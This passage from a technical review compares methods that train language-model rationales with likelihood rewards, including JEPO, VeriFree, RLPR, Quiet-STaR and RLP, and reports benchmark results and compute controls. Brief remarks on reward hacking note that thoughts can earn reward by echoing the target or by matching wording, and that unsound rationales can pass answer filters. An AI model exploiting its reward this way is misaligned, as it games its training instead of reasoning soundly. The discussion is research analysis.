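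Tang and colleagues found that the multi-sample version did noticeably better on MATH than the one-sample version when both used the same four rationales per update. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and a plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and judged JEPO's extra complexity not worthwhile in their setting.

### Training the answer as well as the rationale

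The reward depends on the model's own parameters, so its gradient has a second term. For expected log-probability, the full gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The second term is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, weighted equally after every sampled rationale. In the pear example, half of this training would teach the model to answer "no" after claiming that pears are denser than water. If the objective is expected probability instead, the training after each rationale is weighted by p(y | x, z), and the share that follows the false claim falls to 13%.

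In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that giving answer training the same weight after every rationale encourages bad reasoning. In their example, a rationale ends with 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Training the model to answer 6 after that text reinforces a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Their method, VeriFree, therefore uses p(y | x, z) both as the reward and as the weight on answer training.

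JEPO's multi-sample bound also reduces the weight of bad rationales. Its answer term weights each rationale by its share of the group's total likelihood, so each wrong rationale in the group of four above gets only 6%. Tang and colleagues still found that a small coefficient on the whole term, between 0 and 0.01, worked better on short answers. They suggest that stronger answer training makes the model memorise the answer whatever the rationale, in which case the rationale would influence the answer less even as the objective improved.

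### How four methods define the reward

LaTRO (LaTent Reasoning Optimization), proposed by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, uses the log-probability of the answer and a penalty for drifting from the original model p₀:

$$r(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \beta \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p_0(z \mid x)}$$

VeriFree's reward is p(y | x, z). If only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same expected gradient as sampling an answer and giving it a reward of 0 or 1, but it is less noisy. When the likelihood is 0.3, a sampled reward is 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time.

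Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. They found the product too sensitive to small differences in wording. For example, if a three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score the same answer gets without a rationale, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1:

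$$\hat r(z) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) - \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

The subtracted score is the same for every rationale for a given question. If training also subtracts the group's average reward, this score cancels out and only the clipping makes a difference. Clipping gives a reward of zero to every rationale that is worse than no rationale, so RLPR does not distinguish slightly unhelpful rationales from very misleading ones.

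RLPR's update covers the whole sampled response, including the answer the model wrote. But the reward depends only on the rationale, so right and wrong answers that follow the same rationale get equal weight. When the samples come from the current model, the answer tokens' contribution to the update therefore averages to zero, by the same identity that TRICE uses for its control variate.

| Method | Reward | Training on the reference answer | Main baselines |
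|---|---|---|---|
| LaTRO | Log-probability, minus a penalty for drift | Equal weight after every rationale | Untrained model, supervised fine-tuning |
| JEPO | Contribution to the log of the group's mean probability | Weight proportional to answer likelihood, with an adjustable coefficient | Reinforcement learning with an algebra checker, supervised fine-tuning |
| VeriFree | Probability | Weight equal to the probability | Reinforcement learning with a verifier model |
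| RLPR | Mean token probability, minus the score without a rationale, clipped | None directly | Rule-based checker, verifier model, VeriFree |

### Results on short answers

Chen and colleagues trained three models with LaTRO on GSM8K. With greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 87.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B, and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions gave 75.8%, 57.2% and 73.2%, respectively. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, LaTRO improved on the untrained models by at most 1.6 points. The scores for all the trained models are probably somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. They also had no baseline trained with correct-or-incorrect rewards, so it is unclear from these results how much the likelihood reward itself contributed.

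VeriFree's main baseline was reinforcement learning with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which checked whether answers were equivalent to the reference. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% before training, 65.9% with the verifier and 67.2% with VeriFree. The two methods were almost level for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 47.0% and 46.9%. The verifier baseline also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the two rewards differed in more than how they measured correctness.

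RLPR did better than VeriFree when Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Over seven benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.9%, their own run of VeriFree 49.4%, a method with a verifier model 52.0%, rule-based rewards 52.6%, and RLPR 53.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR had a larger lead over rule-based rewards, scoring 42.3% to their 38.5%. VeriFree also differs from RLPR in how it trains on answers and in being restricted to very short ones, so these scores do not isolate the effect of averaging token probabilities.

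On MATH, Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that used Sympy, a computer algebra program, to check answers. The Sympy method did better on the training questions, but the two methods performed similarly on the test set with an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO reached about 70%, modestly ahead of the Sympy method.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the different rewards in the same training setup, using two models with 3 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with randomly sampled answers.

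| Model and dataset | Correct-or-incorrect reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding and 32 rationales per question, the rewards performed similarly. With four rationales per question, the correct-or-incorrect reward beat log-probability in three of the four cases. With sampled answers, log-probability did much worse throughout.

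Sampling can make a model trained on log-probability less accurate than greedy decoding would. Suppose that, after some rationale, one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 40%. Log-probability is maximized by assigning them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while accuracy is maximized by always choosing the first answer. Greedy decoding is right 60% of the time under either strategy, but sampling from the 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities is right only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time.

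This caution helps because the model is less confident when it is wrong. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers. For Qwen on MATH, it was 1.55 after training on log-probability, 5.85 after training on probability and 8.25 after training on correct-or-incorrect rewards. Fine-tuning on answers without rationales gave 1.99, so here the rationales did help the model predict the answers.

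These results partly reconcile two conflicting reports. Zhou and colleagues reported that log-probability methods consistently did worse than training with a verifier, and suggested that the different objective and equal answer weights were the cause. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe that the log-probability results on MATH in the JEPO paper were poor because answers were sampled instead of decoded greedily.

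### Proofs, free-form answers and disappearing rationales

Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 problems from the Numina mathematics collection. They estimated that Sympy could not verify at least 40% of the answers, such as the statement that x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for all real x. JEPO improved more slowly than Sympy-based training on the Sympy score, but ended slightly ahead when a language model also judged the answers Sympy had rejected. A hybrid that used JEPO only when no sampled answer passed Sympy did well on both measures.

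For proofs, Tang and colleagues measured only the likelihood of the reference text. JEPO reached a better likelihood than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data, for both 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, though each pass takes more compute when the model has to write rationales. The answer term needed a coefficient of about 1 here, and the likelihood ended up worse without it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the rationale for a proof is usually just an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself.

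Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that most of the likelihood rewards nearly eliminated the rationale on such tasks. They trained the same two small models on proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. The table gives the average rationale length in tokens, including about five for formatting.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Log-probability | JEPO | Mean token probability | Probability |
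|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 34 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 15 | 9 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 17 |

In all four cases, log-probability training gave the same perplexity as supervised fine-tuning without rationales, to two decimal places. The model in effect learned to answer directly. With a plain probability reward, the model kept its rationales for proofs, but only because training hardly changed it.

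On the mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability training also shortened rationales at first, but they later grew longer again. Qwen's rationales on MATH averaged 222 tokens before training and 381 after, compared with 452 after training with correct-or-incorrect rewards. VeriFree also lengthened responses, with the average for its 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro rising from 613 to 776.

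The model can write an empty rationale, and training favours it if it gives a higher answer likelihood than the average rationale. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it did at the start of training, when the model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after one of its own rationales. They also drew 1,000 rationales for each of 100 questions per dataset, and found that longer rationales for the same question tended to give the answer a lower log-probability. This explanation of why rationales shorten does not involve the importance weights that shortened them in wake-sleep training.

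Their attempts to preserve the rationale did not improve the results. A stronger KL penalty and an explicit penalty for short rationales kept rationales longer but made the reference answers less likely. They also tried first training the model to predict reference answers after its own rationales, without training the rationales. Rationale lengths then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

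Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. Long rationales may take more training because it is hard to tell which of their many tokens helped. Alternatively, a long answer may let the model do enough reasoning in its hidden computations as it writes. A proof also contains its own written steps, which could leave less for a separate rationale to add. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's better results on proofs came from about ten times as much training, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. JEPO's models were also larger, so it is unclear whether rationales for proofs need more training, a bigger model, or both.

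RLPR's clipping might reduce the pressure towards empty rationales, because if every rationale for a question is worse than none, they and the empty rationale all get zero reward. The mean-probability reward in the table leaves out both the subtraction and the clipping, so its collapse does not show how the full RLPR reward would behave.

### Answers worded differently from the reference

Likelihood rewards measure the probability of one particular string, so a rationale that correctly concludes "1.6" may get a low reward if the reference answer is "8/5". A rationale can also gain reward by making the model more likely to use the reference's notation or style, without improving the reasoning. These problems matter more for proofs and free-form answers, where much of the log-probability may depend on phrasing.

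On Numina, Tang and colleagues found that training with Sympy improved test accuracy but not the likelihood of the reference answers. Sympy accepts any equivalent expression, so the model could become more accurate while moving probability from the reference's wording to another. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen on DeepScaleR with correct-or-incorrect rewards, greedy accuracy rose from 14.0% to 38.3%, but perplexity worsened from 13.1 to 34.9. They scored answers by exact match, so alternative wordings could not have earned reward, and the likely cause there is instead overconfidence in wrong answers.

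The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers. Tang and colleagues consider this impractical in general because it requires listing every acceptable string. Zhou and colleagues approximated it on MATH by sampling answers from a stronger model, keeping those a checker accepted, and training VeriFree on the enlarged set. Accuracy improved slightly, but the method requires a checker, which likelihood rewards are meant to make unnecessary. The sampled-answer weights in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* also depend on a checker.

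Other remedies need no checker but solve only part of the problem. VeriFree limits answers to fewer than seven tokens, which reduces the number of ways to phrase an answer but excludes proofs. RLPR's averaging limits the effect of one unexpected token. However, each later token's probability is conditional on the reference tokens before it, so a rationale that leads to a wrong answer can still score well if the rest of the reference is easy to predict. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* shows the model the reference for some of the samples, which helps its rationales lead to the expected format. This also makes it easier to earn reward through wording alone, because the model can see the exact text it has to make probable.

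## Thoughts trained to predict the next words of ordinary text

Ordinary text has no reference answers, but the next few tokens after any position can serve as y. The latent variable z is a thought, a short rationale that the model writes at that position to improve its prediction of those tokens. A web page of 1,000 tokens supplies nearly 1,000 training examples without any labeling.

In question answering, a likelihood reward can penalise a correct answer for being worded differently from the reference. On raw text, the model has to predict the wording itself, so a thought can earn reward by helping it anticipate the author's style as well as by helping it reason about the content. Most tokens also need no thought. *Quiet-STaR* gives the example of "the person is run-", after which "ing" is almost certain.

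A thought that the model writes from the text so far adds no new evidence about what comes next, so a perfect language model would predict no better with it. Real models can still benefit because writing a thought gives them more computation and lets them split a hard prediction into easier steps. An experiment therefore needs a control with the same amount of extra computation to show that the words of a thought matter.

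### A thought after every token

Quiet-STaR trains a pretrained model on passages of 256 tokens and has it generate a thought after every token. Generating the thoughts one at a time would be very slow. But a model that processes a passage computes next-token probabilities at every position, so a single pass is enough to draw the first token of every thought. Quiet-STaR then lets each thought token use only the passage text that precedes its thought and the earlier tokens of that thought, so each further pass can add one token to every thought. Thoughts of 16 tokens at 256 positions therefore take about 16 sequential passes instead of 4,096.

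Two new tokens mark the start and end of a thought. Their numerical representations begin as copies of the one for the dash, which often signals a pause in writing, and training then adjusts them.

At first, thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text with such interruptions. A small network called the mixing head softens the effect. It reads the model's internal state with and without the thought and outputs a weight w, which combines the two sets of logits:

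$$\ell^{\text{mixed}} = (1-w)\,\ell^{\text{without}} + w\,\ell^{\text{with}}$$

The mixing head also makes training less stable. If w is close to zero, even a thought that predicts the next words perfectly gets almost no reward. But without the mixing head, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its scores on reasoning tasks did not improve.

The reward covers several future tokens, because the very next word may reveal little about whether a thought was useful. For K thoughts at the same position, the reward for thought k is

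$$r_k = \log p^{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x, z_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p^{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x, z_i)$$

A policy gradient makes thoughts with high rewards more probable, while an ordinary likelihood loss trains the predictions themselves.

Suppose the text so far is "A pear is less dense than water, so it" and the next two tokens are "will float". The log-likelihoods below are invented.

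| Thought | "will" | "float" | Total | Reward | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less dense things rise | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Pears ripen in autumn | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Heavy fruit goes down | −0.7 | −3.0 | −3.7 | −1.4 | 0 |

Nearly all of the difference between the three thoughts comes from "float". The reward compares thoughts only with each other. If the model gave "will float" a log-likelihood of −0.6 without any thought, all three thoughts would make the prediction worse, yet the first thought would still earn +1.5.

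The last column differs from the one before it because Quiet-STaR drops negative rewards. This made training more stable, though *Quiet-STaR* acknowledges that it may introduce bias. One likely bias is towards risky thoughts, which help at some positions but can do more harm at others. For example, a habit of thought that gains 1.5 nats at one position and loses 3 at the next loses an average of 0.75 nats per position, but counts as a gain of 0.75 when negative rewards are dropped.

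Comparing several thoughts with each other worked better than comparing a single thought with no thought, by about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. Scoring more than one future token added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA, but scoring more than two gave no further benefit.

### Results with Mistral 7B

The 2024 experiments used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and two collections of web pages, the mostly technical OpenWebMath and the more general C4. The model did not train on either benchmark and had to answer without writing out a solution, apart from its thoughts. The scores are now mainly of historical interest.

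| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. In several runs, however, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. *Quiet-STaR* suggests that the role of the thoughts may change during training because nothing ties them to the benchmark tasks.

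Averaged over all tokens, thoughts barely improved the model's predictions. Most of the gains came on a small share of difficult tokens, often where recalling something helped, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

Thoughts also helped when the model wrote out full solutions. With a majority vote over eight solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. The test used only 128 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

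A baseline trained on the same web text without thoughts controls for the text but not for the extra computation. Pause tokens, which are fixed tokens that each give the model another step of computation but carry no words, come closer to controlling for that computation. According to *Quiet-STaR*, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning with pause tokens raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 26.9% to 28.8% but lowered it on GSM8K. Adding more pause tokens usually made results worse, whereas longer thoughts improved them.

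This comparison suggests that thinking in words helps more than extra computation on pause tokens, but the two experiments differ in other important ways. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark tasks themselves, and their model started almost ten points lower on CommonsenseQA. A closer control would train Mistral 7B on the same web pages but replace each thought with an equal number of pause tokens.

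### Shortening the thoughts and then removing them

Quiet-STaR is slow to use because the model has to generate a thought before every token. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shortened the thoughts in stages. The model was trained for 100 steps with 16 thought tokens per position, then 50 steps with 12 and 50 with 8. A final stage trained it to predict text without thoughts.

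The table gives average scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and two tests of everyday physical and social reasoning. The delay is the time Mistral 7B took to produce its first token after a 256-token prompt.

| Method | Thought tokens | Delay (seconds) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | None | 0.028 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.738 | 39.2 | 57.5 |
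| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | None | 0.028 | 41.0 | 54.4 |

At eight thought tokens, the staged training clearly beat training at that length from the start. Reversing the stages, from short thoughts to long ones, did not help. With Qwen2.5-7B, the original 16-token version still scored highest.

The last row is the most surprising, because the model kept most of its gain without any thoughts. Huang and colleagues conclude that it had internalised the reasoning, but much of the gain may never have depended on the thoughts. A model trained on the same text without thoughts at any stage would help decide between these explanations, but they did not include one. They found that the final stage worked less well when it started from the pretrained model, so the earlier stages contributed something.

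In the formula for the final stage, the reward is the thinking model's loss on a token minus the new model's loss, and it multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability. If the token is the real next token, this rule raises its probability where the new model already predicts it better than the thinking model does, and lowers it where the new model predicts it worse. That is the opposite of imitation, so the actual training probably included something the formula omits.

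The scoring method matters too. For each question, Huang and colleagues divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all permitted answers, and they say their evaluation follows Quiet-STaR's. Suppose a model assigns 40% to the correct option and 15% to each of the other four on every question. It always ranks the correct option first, but it scores 40%. Raising the 40% to 50% would add ten points without changing any of its top choices.

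Some of the reported gains may therefore come from greater confidence, especially since one hundred training steps cover only about 0.2 million tokens of text, too little to teach a model much new mathematics. But greater confidence cannot be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out solutions and took a majority vote over six, the final-stage version of Mistral 7B scored 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with 43.3% before training.

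### Guessing one token after long reasoning

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the likelihood reward with a test of whether the model guesses the next token correctly. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already writes long reasoning. At each chosen position, the model writes eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens, each ending in a guess. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model.

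The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model filtered out positions where the next token was easy to predict. The table shows the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out problems. The original model was fairly uncertain even at the "easy" positions.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
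| Original, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning gave very poor results on this unfamiliar task until the model was trained, after which it beat direct prediction by three to four points. Part of that lead may come from familiarity with the text, since the direct predictor had not trained on these problems.

As with answers to questions, a 0-or-1 reward for guessing the next token favours always choosing the likeliest one. A language model should instead give every possible next token its correct probability, so improving its guesses is different from improving it as a language model.

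The training also improved performance on other tasks. When the model was allowed to reason, training raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On 200 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. Ordinary next-token training on the same corpus reduced accuracy on these problems to 10.7%, but this is a weak control because training on compact human solutions probably disrupted the long reasoning the model relied on.

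Dong and colleagues chose a 0-or-1 reward partly because they believe that a thought can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token. But the model writes its thought before it sees the target, so it can include the target only by guessing it. Such a thought may add little reasoning, but it does not leak the answer as an answer-conditioned generator can.

### Information gain as the reward

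Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, returned to likelihood. Their method picks one random position in each document, samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, and scores each by how much it improves the prediction of the next token:

$$r(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log \bar p(y \mid x)$$

The second term comes from a copy of the model that reads only the text, with no thought added. The copy's parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own. Training changes the probability of the thoughts and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

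RLP subtracts the average reward of the 16 thoughts before each update, so the no-thought score cancels, as the similar term in RLPR would without clipping. A positive reward still means that a thought was better than no thought, but the update doesn't use that comparison. The remaining reward is Quiet-STaR's for a single future token, without the mixing head and with negative values kept. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the moving average helps to prevent reward hacking. They tested four speeds at which it could follow the model, and average accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 39.5%. Since the moving average has no effect on the update as they define it, these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

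As with Quiet-STaR, training can therefore reinforce a thought that is worse than no thought at all. Hatamizadeh and colleagues correctly argue that shifting probability towards the least harmful thought still raises expected reward.

The maximum thought length had a very large effect. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 34.0% before training.

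| Maximum thought length in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.5 |
| 512 tokens | 24.7 |
| 1,024 tokens | 38.9 |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.2 |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.2 |

Training with a 64-token limit reduced GSM8K accuracy from 54.2% to 2.8%. The model may have learned to write briefly everywhere, including in its solutions to test problems. If so, RLP changes how a model writes in general as well as how well it predicts text, and some of the gain at longer limits could also come from the change in writing.

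RLP did better than Reinforcement Pre-Training when both methods trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same documents with about the same number of target tokens. The model trained with RLP scored 46.0% on mathematics and 38.8% on science, compared with 36.7% and 34.4% for the one trained with Reinforcement Pre-Training. This was a hard test for Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Dong and colleagues had applied only to a model that could already reason at length.

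Much of RLP's advantage disappeared after further training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with ordinary training on the same billion tokens, then gave both models the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics. RLP's lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over a conventionally trained version fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Later training evidently supplied much of what RLP had added, although the researchers describe the gains as compounding.

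### Thoughts written with the text in view

Ruan and colleagues let the generator see the passage its thought is supposed to explain. They aim to learn more from a limited amount of text. They split web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write out the missing background and reasoning behind each chunk. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the chunks and thoughts together.

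Each thought goes before or after its chunk of text with equal probability. The model learns to write a thought and then the text when the thought comes first, and to infer the thought from the text when it comes second. The second order makes the same model an answer-conditioned generator. On test questions, the model writes its reasoning in the thought-first format.

Every model in the table trained on about 8 billion tokens in total. In every row except the second, those tokens came from the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web text, repeated or supplemented with generated text.

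| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of new text | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts paired with their chunks | 25.4 | 33.6 |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so that row controls for help from a stronger model. The row with unrelated chunks shows that the thoughts were useful training text in themselves. Pairing each thought with the passage it explained added 3 points on MATH and more than 13 on GSM8K.

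A second experiment uses answer likelihood to choose thoughts, which the first did not, and TinyLlama writes the thoughts itself. The model first trains on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then samples four thoughts for each chunk of a larger corpus. It keeps one at random, with probability proportional to the importance weight w(z) from reweighted wake-sleep, where y is the chunk and x is the text before it. A new model then trains on the chosen thoughts, and the process repeats. Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds when the model answered from worked examples in its prompt, and for four when it was fine-tuned first. Because the initial thoughts came from a stronger model, the experiment does not test whether useful thoughts can develop from likelihood alone.

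### What remains after matching compute

The methods spend very different amounts of computation on each prediction.

| Method | What a thought helps to predict | Text generated for training | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | The next few tokens, at every position | Several short thoughts per position | The same text without thoughts |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | As above, until the final stage | As above, with shorter thoughts later | The pretrained model |
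| Reinforcement Pre-Training | The next token, at uncertain positions | Up to 65,536 tokens per position | Ordinary training on the same text |
| RLP | One token per document | Up to 32,768 tokens per document | Ordinary training on 35 times as much text |
| Latent thoughts | A chunk of about eight sentences | About 2.3 tokens per token of text | An equal number of training tokens |

Only RLP was compared with a control meant to match its total computation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 34.2% before training and 43.4% after RLP on 170 million tokens. Ordinary training gave 35.0% on the same number of tokens and 38.0% on 6 billion. The larger control therefore accounts for 3.9 of the 9.2 points gained, leaving 5.3 points, or 58%, for RLP.

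That share may be too high. Hatamizadeh and colleagues counted each generated token as one training token, which they call generous to the control because generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so by their ratio each thought token takes about a third more arithmetic than they counted.

The control may also have learned less from its text than it could have. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at 0.000001. Ruan and colleagues tried several rates for continued training of TinyLlama and chose one a hundred times higher. The best rate for a different model may well be lower, but a fair comparison would tune the rate for the control.

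The equal budget of 8 billion training tokens doesn't count the 1.1 billion tokens GPT-4o-mini generated to write the latent thoughts. The paraphrases are a fairer baseline because they required a similar amount of generated text. Training on thoughts gave scores 6.0 points higher on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K than training on paraphrases. These differences are 31% and 45% of the gains over training on repeated text. When TinyLlama writes its own thoughts, it samples four per chunk, so it generates roughly 18 billion tokens in each round to train on 13 billion.

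Even when models are trained with the same amount of compute, one that has learned to write longer solutions can use more steps on each benchmark question. To separate the effect of the words from that of the extra steps, researchers would need to test the same model with its thoughts replaced by equally long filler. The final stage of Fast Quiet-STaR removed the thoughts altogether and lost less than a point on Mistral 7B, so at least in that experiment, most of the gain did not depend on written thoughts at test time.

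## Whether rationales selected for usefulness stay coherent and on topic

Training on rationales that a careful reader would reject can still make a model more accurate, as happened with the rationales that Horvitz and colleagues generated with a diffusion model. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether rationales are coherent.

A rationale is coherent if it is fluent, on topic, and valid from step to step. It can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two. In these invented rationales, the question is again whether a pear would sink in water, and the correct answer is "no".

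| What fails | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Birne 0.6, water 1.0, 0.6 < 1.0, also floats up |
| Relevance to the topic | Pears ripen in autumn. Autumn follows summer. So pears ripen after summer. |
| Validity | A pear is heavier than a cork. Corks float. So a pear floats too. |

The three faults affect answer likelihood very differently. The half-German shorthand would probably make "no", the correct answer to whether the pear sinks, very likely, as long as the model can follow it. The remark about autumn leaves doesn't help the model answer. The argument from corks is invalid, but it ends by stating that the pear floats, so it can receive as much reward as the sound argument from density. An invalid step lowers the reward only if it makes the right answer less likely.

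### How lucky guesses pass the filter

The earlier estimate of lucky guesses in STaR's training data has a general form. If a share s of a model's rationales is sound and always leads to the right answer, while the rest lead to a random guess among k options, the unsound share of what an answer filter keeps is

$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With s = 0.5, this is 17% for five options and 33% for two.

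The filter keeps only one in k of the unsound rationales, so it multiplies the odds of sound to unsound ones by k. If the retrained model wrote sound rationales in the same proportion as its training data, the next round would multiply the odds by k again. With five answer options (k = 5) and even odds at the start, the unsound share would fall from 50% to 17%, then to 4%.

This calculation is too optimistic, because a model may know the answer without sound reasoning, and sound reasoning may still be followed by a wrong answer. If sound rationales lead to the right answer with probability a and unsound ones with probability g, each round multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by a/g. GPT-J scored 60.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone, so the table includes a model that scores the same after an unsound rationale (g = 0.6). It assumes that sound rationales always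 lead to the right answer (a = 1).

| Success rate after unsound rationales (g) | Unsound share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (guessing among five) | 50% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 (guessing between two) | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.6 (knowing many answers already) | 50% | 38% | 26% | 18% |

The better a model is at answering directly, the less we can learn about its reasoning from the filter. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer less often than guessing does (a < g), filtering makes sound reasoning rarer. This can happen when long derivations often contain slips and quick hunches are usually right.

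### Spurious programs

Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates questions or commands into programs, faced the same problem before large language models. They often trained a parser on questions and correct results without the programs that connect them. The program is then the latent variable z, and a program that produces the right result for the wrong reason is called spurious.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, use a table of an athlete's races as an example. The question is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the first-place rows and returns the venue of the last one. Two spurious programs also return Thailand. One returns the venue of the first-place row with the longest time, and the other takes the year in the table's last row, subtracts one, and looks up the venue for that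 year.

In this work, spurious programs greatly outnumbered correct ones. On average, about 25,000 programs per question gave the right answer. In a smaller set of questions with a known correct program, an average of about 3,000 per question were equivalent to it. If the two sets of questions are comparable, only about one in eight of the programs that gave the right answer was correct.

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) studied a task where commands change a small scene. They found at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the correct result, but almost all were spurious, meaning they did not follow the command's meaning. For example, one command tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue, and a spurious program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1. Training on that program would teach the parser that "man in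 the yellow hat" means a person in a red shirt.

Guu and colleagues identify two ways in which training entrenches such programs. First, the parser's current probabilities guide its search, so it tends to find programs that are already probable and miss a correct one that is improbable. Second, the gradient weights successful programs by their current probability, which would be a problem even if the search found every program. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight. Maximising log-likelihood instead of expected reward gives hard examples more weight in total but does not change the ratio between the two programs' weights.

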